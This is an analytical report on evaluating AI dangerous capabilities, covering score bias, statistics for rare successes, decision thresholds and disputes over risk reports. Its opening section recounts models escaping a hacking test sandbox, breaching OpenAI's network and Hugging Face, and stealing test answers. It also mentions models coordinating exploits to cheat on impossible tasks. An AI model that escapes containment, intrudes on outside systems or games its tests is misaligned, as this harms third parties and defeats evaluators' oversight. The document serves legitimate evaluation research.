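### When cheating requires the ability being tested

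The most serious known case of cheating came to light in July 2026. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether models can carry out advanced cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) says the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, both with reduced refusals. OpenAI had left its usual filters off to estimate the models' maximum ability.

The test environment had no direct internet access and could reach only an internal server that supplied software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server, used it to move through OpenAI's research network, and reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took test solutions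 from its production database.

Any marks the models gained on ExploitGym through the break-in were entirely B, an undeserved gain. But the break-in was stronger evidence of hacking ability than a good score would have been, because the targets were real and nobody had planted the flaws. An evaluator who marked the attempts as failures would have recorded a lower hacking score for models that had just broken into two companies' systems. The equation applies to a particular ability, so the same action can be an undeserved gain on the test and still demonstrate the ability behind it. Copying the answers to a biology quiz, by contrast, would show nothing about a model's knowledge of biology.

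Tasks that are impossible by mistake can make cheating more likely, because they leave no honest way to succeed. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI models in training received such tasks and used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. In one of AISI's hacking tests, also impossible by mistake, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. Impossible tasks lower the scores of models that follow the rules and may raise the scores of those that cheat.

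### Which error is larger?

On average, test conditions push children's scores down or up by modest amounts, and which error is larger depends on the child. A gifted girl who is new to English and has never seen such a test probably scores too low, while a heavily tutored classmate may score too high.

For AI models, the largest measured effects are much bigger, and they also occur in both directions. A small computing budget hid about a year of progress on AISI's hacking tasks, and how METR treated cheating changed its estimate by even more. But evaluators can correct inflated scores more easily than deflated ones, because they can read the transcripts of the successes, which are limited in number. From a failure, they may learn what went wrong with one set-up, but not what the model would have achieved with a better prompt or another 50 million tokens. Careful dangerous-capability evaluations,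 in which people read the transcripts, therefore probably understate ability more often than they overstate it. Old public benchmarks that nobody checks for memorised answers may well overstate it more often.

Whether a score is too high or too low also depends on who would use the model. A test with expert prompts and a huge budget may give about the right score for a state programme but overestimate what novices like those in the biology trials could do.

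An evaluator could measure both errors at once by crossing two changes, as in this example with invented scores:

| | Published questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary set-up | 50% | 40% |
| Best available set-up | 70% | 58% |

The model scores 10 points higher on published questions than on new ones with the ordinary set-up, so B is about 10. The better set-up adds 18 points on new questions, so U is at least 18. The usual score of 50% is therefore at least 8 points too low, even though memorised answers inflate it. If U had been 10, the two errors would have cancelled out.

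This works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones, which the evaluator can check by giving both sets to experts who have seen neither. The estimate of U is still a minimum, because someone may find a better set-up. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model stops solving additional tasks as its budget grows. That would address scores lowered by too little computing power, but not those lowered by a poor prompt or a missing tool.

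Evaluators could also retest a model a year after its release, using the prompts and tools developed since then. If the model scores much higher on equally hard questions that it cannot have seen, the original test underestimated its ability by that difference. Repeating this for several models would give a rough estimate of how much to add to new models' scores.

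## Rare successes in repeated attempts

Even with a good set-up, a model may succeed at a dangerous task only once in many attempts. Whether evaluators see a success depends largely on how many attempts they run. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and the model completed the attack in three of them. If its true success rate is 30%, a single attempt would fail 70% of the time, and three attempts would all fail 34% of the time.

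Ten attempts still give only a rough estimate, since three successes are compatible with any success rate from about 7% to 65%. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version of the model finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. If the two versions were equally good, they would still differ by at least this much in about a quarter of comparisons. In three of ten attempts, the newer version also finished a second simulation that no model had finished before.

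### What a run of failures rules out

When every attempt fails, an evaluator can still calculate an upper limit on the success rate. If the rate is p and attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failures | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
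| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

If a model fails all n of its attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is close to 3/n when n is above about 30. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts.

If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 100 attempts has about a 99% chance of recording only failures. Yet a million uses will produce about 100 successes. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 failures in a row. That would cost $300 for a question that takes one cent of computing per attempt, and about $7.5 million for a task as expensive as rebuilding gotree, at $251 per attempt. The limit applies only to the task and set-up tested, and a better prompt could have a much higher success rate.

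### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure of success over repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. Chen, Tworek and colleagues used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Their best version solved 37.7% of 164 problems with one attempt at each, and 77.5% with 100 attempts at each.

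To estimate pass@k for one problem, an evaluator makes n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts at each problem. If two of the 200 succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 75%. Treating the success rate as exactly 1% and calculating 1 − 0.99^100 gives 63%. This shortcut is too low on average, while the longer formula is right.

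*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the formula assumes independent attempts and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. If n and k are both 100, the estimate for a single problem can only be 0% or 100%. If no attempt succeeds, the estimate is zero for every k, and the upper limit in the table summarizes the evidence better.

An average success rate is a poor guide to pass@k. Suppose two models each succeed in 1% of their attempts at a set of 100 tasks. The first has a 1% chance on every task, while the second always solves one task and never solves the others. After 100 attempts at each task, the first model would solve about 63 tasks and the second would still solve only one. METR's results are closer to the second case, because a model's attempts at a given task usually all succeeded or all failed.

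*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that if success rates vary between problems according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts eventually falls as a power of k. For example, if the rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that share is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. If every problem had a success rate of 50%, only 0.1% would remain unsolved after ten attempts. The benefit of very many attempts therefore depends almost entirely on how many problems have success rates close to zero, which are the hardest rates to measure.

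Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, used a beta distribution to predict pass@k for more attempts than an evaluator has the budget to run. They fitted it to the counts of successes and failures, and used most of their attempts on the problems with the fewest successes. They predicted results for up to 1,000 attempts from an average of 100 or fewer per problem, and checked the predictions against 10,000 real attempts. Their predictions were more accurate than those of older methods, one of which often predicted that models would solve more than 100% of the problems.

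With 10,000 attempts per problem, Kazdan and colleagues could not check success rates below about 1 in 10,000. Their method also assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones, so an attacker who reads an error message and corrects the next attempt may succeed much sooner than it predicts.

### When a rare success matters

A rare success is useful to someone who can recognise it and retry with little effort. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes perfect recognition. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing among the 100 programs without testing them, by taking the one the model gave the highest average probability per token. This solved 44.5% of the problems, so making 100 attempts improved the result only about a sixth as much without a test as with one.

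On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random has about a 94% chance of giving the right answer at least once in ten attempts, but its user won't know which answer is right.

The cost of a success depends on the cost of checking:

expected cost of one success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

If an attempt costs $1, checking is free and the success rate is 1 in 1,000, a success costs about $1,000. If each check requires a $500 laboratory experiment, a success costs about $501,000. Failed attempts can also expose an attacker. If each attempt on a live network has a 1% chance of getting the attacker locked out, a method that works once in 1,000 attempts has only about a 9% chance of working before the attacker is locked out.

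Evaluators should therefore set k to the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make. An attacker who can test exploits on a private copy of the software may be able to try thousands of times, so a success rate of 1 in 1,000 is worrying. For a novice growing a virus, pass@1 or pass@3 is probably more realistic.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Most methods for estimating very low rates measure how often a model behaves badly rather than its ability. A model that can give a dangerous recipe but refuses all but one of 10,000 requests has the full ability, and the rate of 1 in 10,000 measures its safeguards. By contrast, a model that succeeds at a cyberattack once in 10,000 full-effort attempts has a marginal ability. Bad behaviour can also do harm without anyone recognising or selecting it, as when an agent deletes a customer's files. Still, some of the mathematics may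 apply to measuring ability.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, test a few hundred prompts and forecast the worst result among tens of thousands. For each prompt they measure the elicitation probability, p, the chance that one response contains the harmful content. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies that under fairly general conditions the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to those ten scores and extend it to the larger number of prompts.

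In a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, the worst 1% each have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and the worst prompt has a probability of 10^−4. Going from the worst 1 in 100 to the worst 1 in 1,000 cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If every further tenfold increase in rarity cuts it by another third, it will be about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for the worst of 100,000, which is a probability of about 1 in 60. This forecast is sensitive to the probability of the worst prompt in the test. If that were 10^−4.5 instead, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 would be about 1 in 340.

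Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. Forecasts that are too high are safer for a developer than forecasts that are too low. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

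The forecast assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones, but attackers change prompts that fail. It also relies on only ten results. To save money, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test with full responses, their predictions of whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

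An evaluator of hacking ability could try the same approach by measuring a model's success rate on several hundred software flaws and forecasting its rate on the easiest of 100,000. But while a developer can read the probability of a sentence directly from the model in one step, measuring a success rate of 1 in 10,000 on an hour-long task would require tens of thousands of attempts for each flaw.

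### Sampling from an unsafe version

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a single prompt. They first gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely word at every step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

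Another AI model judged the answers, and with so many answers, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would, through these errors alone, flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests. The judge must have been more accurate than that on Olmo's answers, or the 17.9% figure would have been much higher. Anyone measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 needs a judge with a much lower rate of false alarms, or people to check the apparent successes.

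Generating 10,000 answers per prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model with activation steering, which changes the model's internal state as it runs, in this case to weaken its tendency to refuse. They collect answers from the unsafe version and correct for how much more likely it was to produce them:

estimated rate = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version]

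Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version does so half the time. Out of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful. Their average weight is 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, which is 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original, an evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

In their tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling for the same accuracy. It has several weak points:

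- The unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original could. If it rarely produces one kind, the estimate will usually be too low.
- The weights become very uneven for long answers. If the ratio of the two probabilities averages 0.99 per token, it falls to about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 tokens, and a few answers can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by using the unsafe version only for the start of an answer and then switching to the original.
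- The method requires access to the model's weights, which most outside evaluators of leading models lack.
- Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with direct sampling only for requests that had produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000. Some of their estimates are below one in a billion, and nobody has checked those.

A precise estimate for one prompt may not apply to another with the same meaning. When Angell and colleagues used 25 paraphrases of each request, one paraphrase raised the chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19%.

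Importance sampling is harder to use for estimating ability than for estimating how often a model fails to refuse. Weakening a model's refusals makes it more likely to write things it could already write. To estimate the rate of rare hacking successes, an evaluator would need a version of the model that is much better at hacking but similar enough to the original to keep the importance weights manageable. That similarity would have to hold over attempts that can run to millions of tokens.

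### Searching for rare behaviour in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RARETRAP, a method that needs only a model's responses. It searches for prompts that cause extreme behaviour and calculates how common they are. The paper studies very long responses and endless repetition, which are more a waste of computing than a danger.

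RARETRAP starts with 1,000 random prompts of about 40 tokens each and keeps the 10% that produce the most extreme responses. It then makes small changes to those prompts, accepts only changes that keep the response at least that extreme, and again keeps the top 10%. Each stage represents prompts a tenth as common as those in the stage before. Engineers have long used this technique, called subset simulation, to estimate how often structures fail.

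For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, the top tenth of the first prompts produced responses of at least 878 tokens. This cutoff rose to 1,719 and then 8,118 tokens in the next two stages, and about a third of the final set reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability of reaching the target is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 responses, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one response that long. Eshra and colleagues advertise estimates from "as few as 200 evaluations", but that applies only to behaviour that occurs at least 10% of the time. Rarer cases took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations.

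Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with direct sampling in four cases and found good agreement, but they don't claim accuracy for much rarer behaviour. A bigger limitation is that the prompts are nearly random strings, which RARETRAP builds from the vocabulary of a second model. Changing that second model changed some estimates more than 50-fold. For one Nvidia model, the estimated chance of an overlong response was 54.5% with prompts built from one vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts built from another. The results can help compare models on the same prompts, but they don't predict what ordinary users will encounter.

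The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the behaviour of interest. When the score is response length, it is always possible to select the longest tenth. But if a hacking test records only success or failure and the first 1,000 attempts all fail, there is no way to choose the best 100.

### Splitting a long task into milestones

Counting completed steps gives evaluators such a score. In AISI's ten attempts with Mythos Preview, the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, so it averaged about 18 steps in its seven failed attempts. If all ten attempts had failed, that progress would still have distinguished the model from one that failed at the first step.

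In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed using milestones to calculate the success rate itself. The evaluator starts the model at each milestone in turn, as if it had completed everything before, and multiplies the results:

P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × … × P(last milestone, given the one before)

If a task has ten stages and the model passes each half the time, its success rate on the whole task is 1 in 1,024. A hundred attempts at the whole task would probably produce no successes, but testing each stage a hundred times would give an estimate of the success rate with a standard error of about a third of its value.

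In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method on ten tasks that models of the time could sometimes complete, so that they could compare its estimates with real success rates. When they counted a run as successful only if the model passed every milestone in order, only one of the ten true rates fell outside its estimated interval. When they counted any run with the right final answer, as an attacker would, seven fell outside. These estimates were consistently too low because models sometimes found the answer after skipping a milestone or passing the milestones in a different order.

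This bias is dangerous when an evaluation is meant to rule out a capability. If a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a network along the planned route and a further 8% chance by other routes, the milestone method gives an estimate of 2%. More attempts would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. The method can also overestimate the chance of success if the evaluator starts each stage from a human expert's tidy work, since the model might have left itself a worse starting point. Højmark and colleagues avoided this by starting each stage from the model's own successful work on earlier stages.

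They found a worse bias in a second proposal, in which an expert chooses the most promising of several possible next actions. The more the expert has to help, the lower the estimate. At each step, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1 / (i × (i + 1)), where i is the model's ranking of the option the expert chose. This factor is one half even when the expert accepts the model's first choice, so a model that needed no help in ten steps would get an estimate of 1 in 1,024. The estimates had little correlation with the true success rates.

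Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing better methods from the study of rare events, and RARETRAP later applied such methods to prompts. In tests of ability, milestones are more reliable for recording where a model gets stuck than for calculating its chance of success.

### The best of several scores

Taking the best result of many attempts is like taking a child's best score over several sittings, which overstates the child's ability. Suppose a boy's true score is 125 on the ability test, which has a standard error of 4.7, and a school requires 130. He has about a 15% chance of reaching it in one sitting. If the school counts his best score, his chance rises to 47% with four sittings and 79% with ten, even if he learns nothing from practice. The best of his ten scores will average about 132.

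The boy's best score of the ten was raised by lucky measurement error, and he would probably score closer to 125 if he sat the test again. A working cyberattack, by contrast, still works however many attempts failed before it. If a model produces one in 1,000 attempts, pass@1,000 correctly describes what someone with 1,000 attempts could get from it, but this doesn't mean the model will succeed on its next attempt.

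The highest of several noisy test scores tends to overstate a model's ability, just as it did the boy's. If a model has an independent 60% chance of getting each of 100 quiz questions right, its score will vary by about five points from run to run, and the best of ten runs will average between 67% and 68%. A developer who compared that best score with a 65% cutoff would be judging the model mostly on luck.

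Elicitation can introduce this bias unintentionally. An evaluator who tries 20 equally good prompts on that quiz and reports the highest score will overstate the model's score by about nine points. The evaluator can avoid this by using half the questions to choose the prompt and the other half to measure the score.

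## Deciding when no test can rule a capability out

A developer has to decide what to do with a new model even if the tests leave its abilities unclear. Decision theory has a simple rule for this, based on the probability that the model is above the capability threshold and how bad each possible mistake would be.

### The cost of each mistake

| | Truly above the threshold | Truly below it |
|---|---|---|
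| Act | 0 | C |
| Don't act | M | 0 |

For a school, acting means giving a child a place. For a developer, it means adding safeguards. C is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed case, both compared with making the right decision. If p is the probability that the examinee is above the threshold, the expected loss is (1 − p) × C from acting and p × M from not acting. Acting is therefore better when:

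p > C / (C + M)

If a school thinks wasting a place is as bad as leaving out a child who needed it, it should admit any child who is more likely than not to be above the cutoff. If the cutoff is the top 1% and the school uses the earlier ability test, with its reliability of 0.90, that means admitting children who score about 137 or higher. A school that accepts scores down to 128, where a child has a 4% chance of being above the cutoff, is acting as if missing a child were 24 times as bad as wasting a place. That might be reasonable for an after-school club with room to spare. For a grade skip, a school might think wrongly advancing a child is three times as bad as missing one, and so require a 75% chance.

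Now suppose that safeguards would cost an AI developer $50 million in delays and lost customers. If the model is above the threshold, the safeguards would prevent an expected $10 billion of harm, for example by removing a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. M is $10 billion minus the $50 million cost of the safeguards, so the developer should use them if the probability that the model is above the threshold exceeds 0.5%. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain. But even if the expected harm were ten times smaller, the cutoff would be only 5%.

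The developer bears most of C, while other people would suffer most of M. If the developer counted only the 1% of the harm that it might have to pay for, its cutoff would rise from 0.5% to 50%. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to check the decision.

### What a negative result is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is above the threshold after a test has failed to show it. If the test never raises a false alarm:

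probability after a negative = prior × (1 − sensitivity) / [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + 1 − prior]

Suppose a model has a 30% probability of being above the threshold before the test (the prior), and the test has a sensitivity of 43%, the earlier figure for finding the top 1% with a reliability of 0.70. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would be above the threshold, and the test would miss 171 of them. The 700 below it would also test negative. A model that tests negative therefore still has a probability of 171 / 871, or about 20%, of being above the threshold.

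| Sensitivity | Prior of 5% | Prior of 30% | Prior of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 2.9% | 20% | 57% |
| 76% | 1.2% | 9.3% | 36% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.4% | 2.3% |

With a prior of 30%, a test needs a sensitivity of about 99% for a negative result to bring the probability below the 0.5% cutoff in the example. Evaluators can't show that a dangerous-capability evaluation is that sensitive, since they have no list of models known to be above the threshold. The prior also rises as each generation of models gets closer to the threshold, so a negative result that was reassuring two years ago may not be today.

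A second independent test with a sensitivity of 43% would lower the 20% to about 12%. If a bad prompt spoiled both tests, the figure would stay at 20%.

When a test sets no upper limit on a model's capability, as happened with Claude Mythos 5, evaluators have to rely mostly on prior expectations. In 2025, METR's judgments already depended partly on trends. It concluded that further development of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk over the next six months if trends held, but it could not rule out a sharp break. It also used the model's written reasoning and OpenAI's statements about the model.

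### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against its use in making weapons. The company had clearly ruled out that earlier models were above its threshold, but it could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model was above the threshold. Anthropic has since promised to keep its protections at least this strong. They include filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls.

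In September 2026, Anthropic was also uncertain about its verdict on biological weapons for Claude Fable 5.1, and it released the model with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

This approach lets a developer act before it knows what the model can do. The exemptions make a false alarm less harmful, because a biologist with approved access can keep working. But the approach needs a safeguard that works without much expense or disruption. Filters on customers' requests, for example, do little about a model that speeds up AI research inside the company.

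### Asking the researchers who use it

Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out its next level of capability in AI research. In early 2026 the company therefore asked 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

Researchers who use a model every day see it fail at work that no benchmark includes, such as choosing which experiment to run next, and they can give their opinions within days. But they work for the company that wants to release the model, and they may all miss the same things, so 16 opinions can provide much less evidence than 16 independent tests.

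The question about replacing a researcher is also easy to answer "no", because a model could do nine-tenths of the job and still not replace anyone. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates very roughly that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to account for the company's recent progress, and notes that staff informally report a factor of about 12. If these figures are even half right, most of the danger from automated research could arrive while every respondent was still truthfully answering "no".

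Self-reported gains are unreliable too. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR found that the typical respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR saw reasons to doubt gains that large.

### Measuring what people can do with a model

An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with people who don't. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend also testing the AI alone, to check whether users are simply passing on its answers. They measure uplift by dividing people's performance with AI by their performance without it. If nobody can do a harmful task without AI but someone can with it, the ratio is infinite, which they regard as the most serious warning.

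Because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying uplift, such as a fivefold one. If a trial finds no significant difference, they want researchers to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude an uplift of that size.

The laboratory trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran with novices looks better by this standard than it did earlier. It was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of finishing, but it had about a 99% chance of detecting a fivefold increase in the share of people who finished. Its interval for success on a typical task also excludes a fivefold uplift, though not a twofold one.

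A small uplift on each step can matter if a project has many steps. If a project has five steps and AI makes each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project becomes more than five times as likely to succeed. A trial that measures steps separately therefore needs a much stricter limit than one that measures the whole project.

Uplift trials provide the most direct evidence about misuse, but they take months, and developers may have released stronger models by the time the results appear. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores and running trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. Those predictions could be very poor among leading models with similar scores.

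Anthropic has used a quicker exercise with experts, and Mowshowitz quotes its results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In a task on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

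Both time estimates are weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide, because they required people to imagine working without the model. The low feasibility scores do support Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 was below the higher weapons threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but wants to know what score would have changed it. Naming that score in advance would make it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result.

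### Changing the threshold

Developers can also change what they are trying to rule out. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers updated thresholds for AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the weapons threshold used to apply to models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups and now applies to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic concluded that its models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Given that conclusion, the old threshold would have been hard to rule out.

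The new wording is defensible, because "significantly help" is vague and a shortage of expertise holds back most groups. But raising a threshold as models approach it reduces alarms without adding any evidence about the models. Anthropic could answer this objection by reporting its verdicts under both definitions for a year or two.

The new threshold for AI research in Anthropic's policy depends partly on the speed of progress. That speed has doubled if one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the old rate. The old rate is the fastest rate over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

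Measuring speed can reveal the effect of abilities that no individual task tests. Its main weakness is that a change in speed is clear only after it has lasted a while, though the policy also covers a doubling of speed that Anthropic expects.

In August, Anthropic reported that it had not reached this threshold, but added that "we are less confident in this assessment" (quoted in SiliconANGLE). Anthropic was less sure still in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company still called it plausible in the private version that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

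### Looking inside the company

METR could make that calculation because it had begun to rely less on its own tests and more on developers' internal information. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, along with its knowledge of earlier models. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. METR (2026) concluded from a similar mix of evidence that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

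*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a separate investigation by a small METR team, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

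The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. That range is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below two. The team also had other evidence, but outsiders cannot check most of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

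Reviewers with internal access can learn things that no outside test can show, such as whether a company's research has sped up. But the company chooses what to show them, and readers have to trust the reviewers. The terms of access also matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, although Anthropic removed nothing. In the later investigation, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

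METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks the company has crossed it. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Mowshowitz objected when Anthropic decided a few days later that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered it.

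The loss table supports Cotra and Mowshowitz's position here, even if the true figure is slightly below two. Anthropic's planned measures for this threshold include security research, detailed records of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports. These are expensive, but they would still be useful if the company adopted them six months too early. A 30% or 40% chance of having crossed the threshold should be more than enough to justify them.

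### The dispute over rule-outs

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best set-up. In one case from that period, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in the original test. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

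Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for misuse. Evaluators don't need to find everything a model can do if they are better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses. They might do this by training the model on dangerous tasks while keeping attackers from stealing it. Barnett and Thiergart think the evaluations of the time fell well short of this standard. They also argue that the exception does not cover a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human had brought out.

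Tests cannot provide certainty, but the decision rule only requires a low enough probability. We can conclude without a new test that GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page, could not design a virus. The lack of certainty is a much bigger problem for a leading model with a 30% prior probability of having the capability, because an imperfect test may leave the probability far above the cutoff.

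Other people think developers exaggerate dangers they have not demonstrated. Claude Mythos Preview's lead in developing exploits seems to have been real, so it is not a good example of a false alarm, although Epoch AI describes some sceptics who called it one.

The general worry about false alarms is still reasonable. If filters wrongly blocked one in 1,000 of 10 million harmless biology questions each month, 10,000 questions would go unanswered, some perhaps from people developing vaccines. And if tests can never rule out a danger, a developer that assumes the danger is present will never have grounds to remove a safeguard. But in practice developers can adjust safeguards, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards on one public model in 2026.

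Withholding a model has far greater drawbacks than filtering its answers. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument is also weak against filters, because a developer can add them without pausing development.

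How far precaution should go depends on how well the safeguards work. Suppose safeguards leave $1 billion of expected harm if the model is above the threshold, and withholding the model would cost $5 billion in lost research and other benefits. Withholding it would not be worthwhile even if the developer were certain it was above the threshold. If weaker safeguards left $50 billion of expected harm, the developer should withhold the model whenever the probability that it is above the threshold exceeds 10%. So when ability tests can't lower that probability, testing the safeguards may be more useful to the developer's decision.

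### Offering advanced work to everyone

Some schools could avoid most of this by offering advanced work widely and seeing who succeeds. David Lohman approved of a partial version of this, which makes the top 15–25% of local children eligible. A school might let 300 of its 1,000 pupils try a six-week course in advanced mathematics. Those who couldn't keep up would return to their usual lessons having lost little, and a child the school overlooked could join the next course. The course would also be a better test than any proxy, because it would measure the ability the school cares about.

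For severe AI risks, the first clear success could be a catastrophe, and a long period without one is weak evidence of safety. By the formula used earlier for runs of failed attempts, ten years without a catastrophe would be compatible with a risk of up to 26% a year, even if the models and their users stayed the same.

A developer can apply part of this idea by giving a model to a small group first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The developer then learns what the model can do in real work while keeping it away from most attackers. However, the companies in such a group aren't trying to cause harm, so their experience is weak evidence of what an attacker would do with the model. Wide release with close monitoring makes more sense when the possible harms are small and reversible, such as an agent sending a mistaken refund, because the developer can learn from the first few cases and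 fix the problem.
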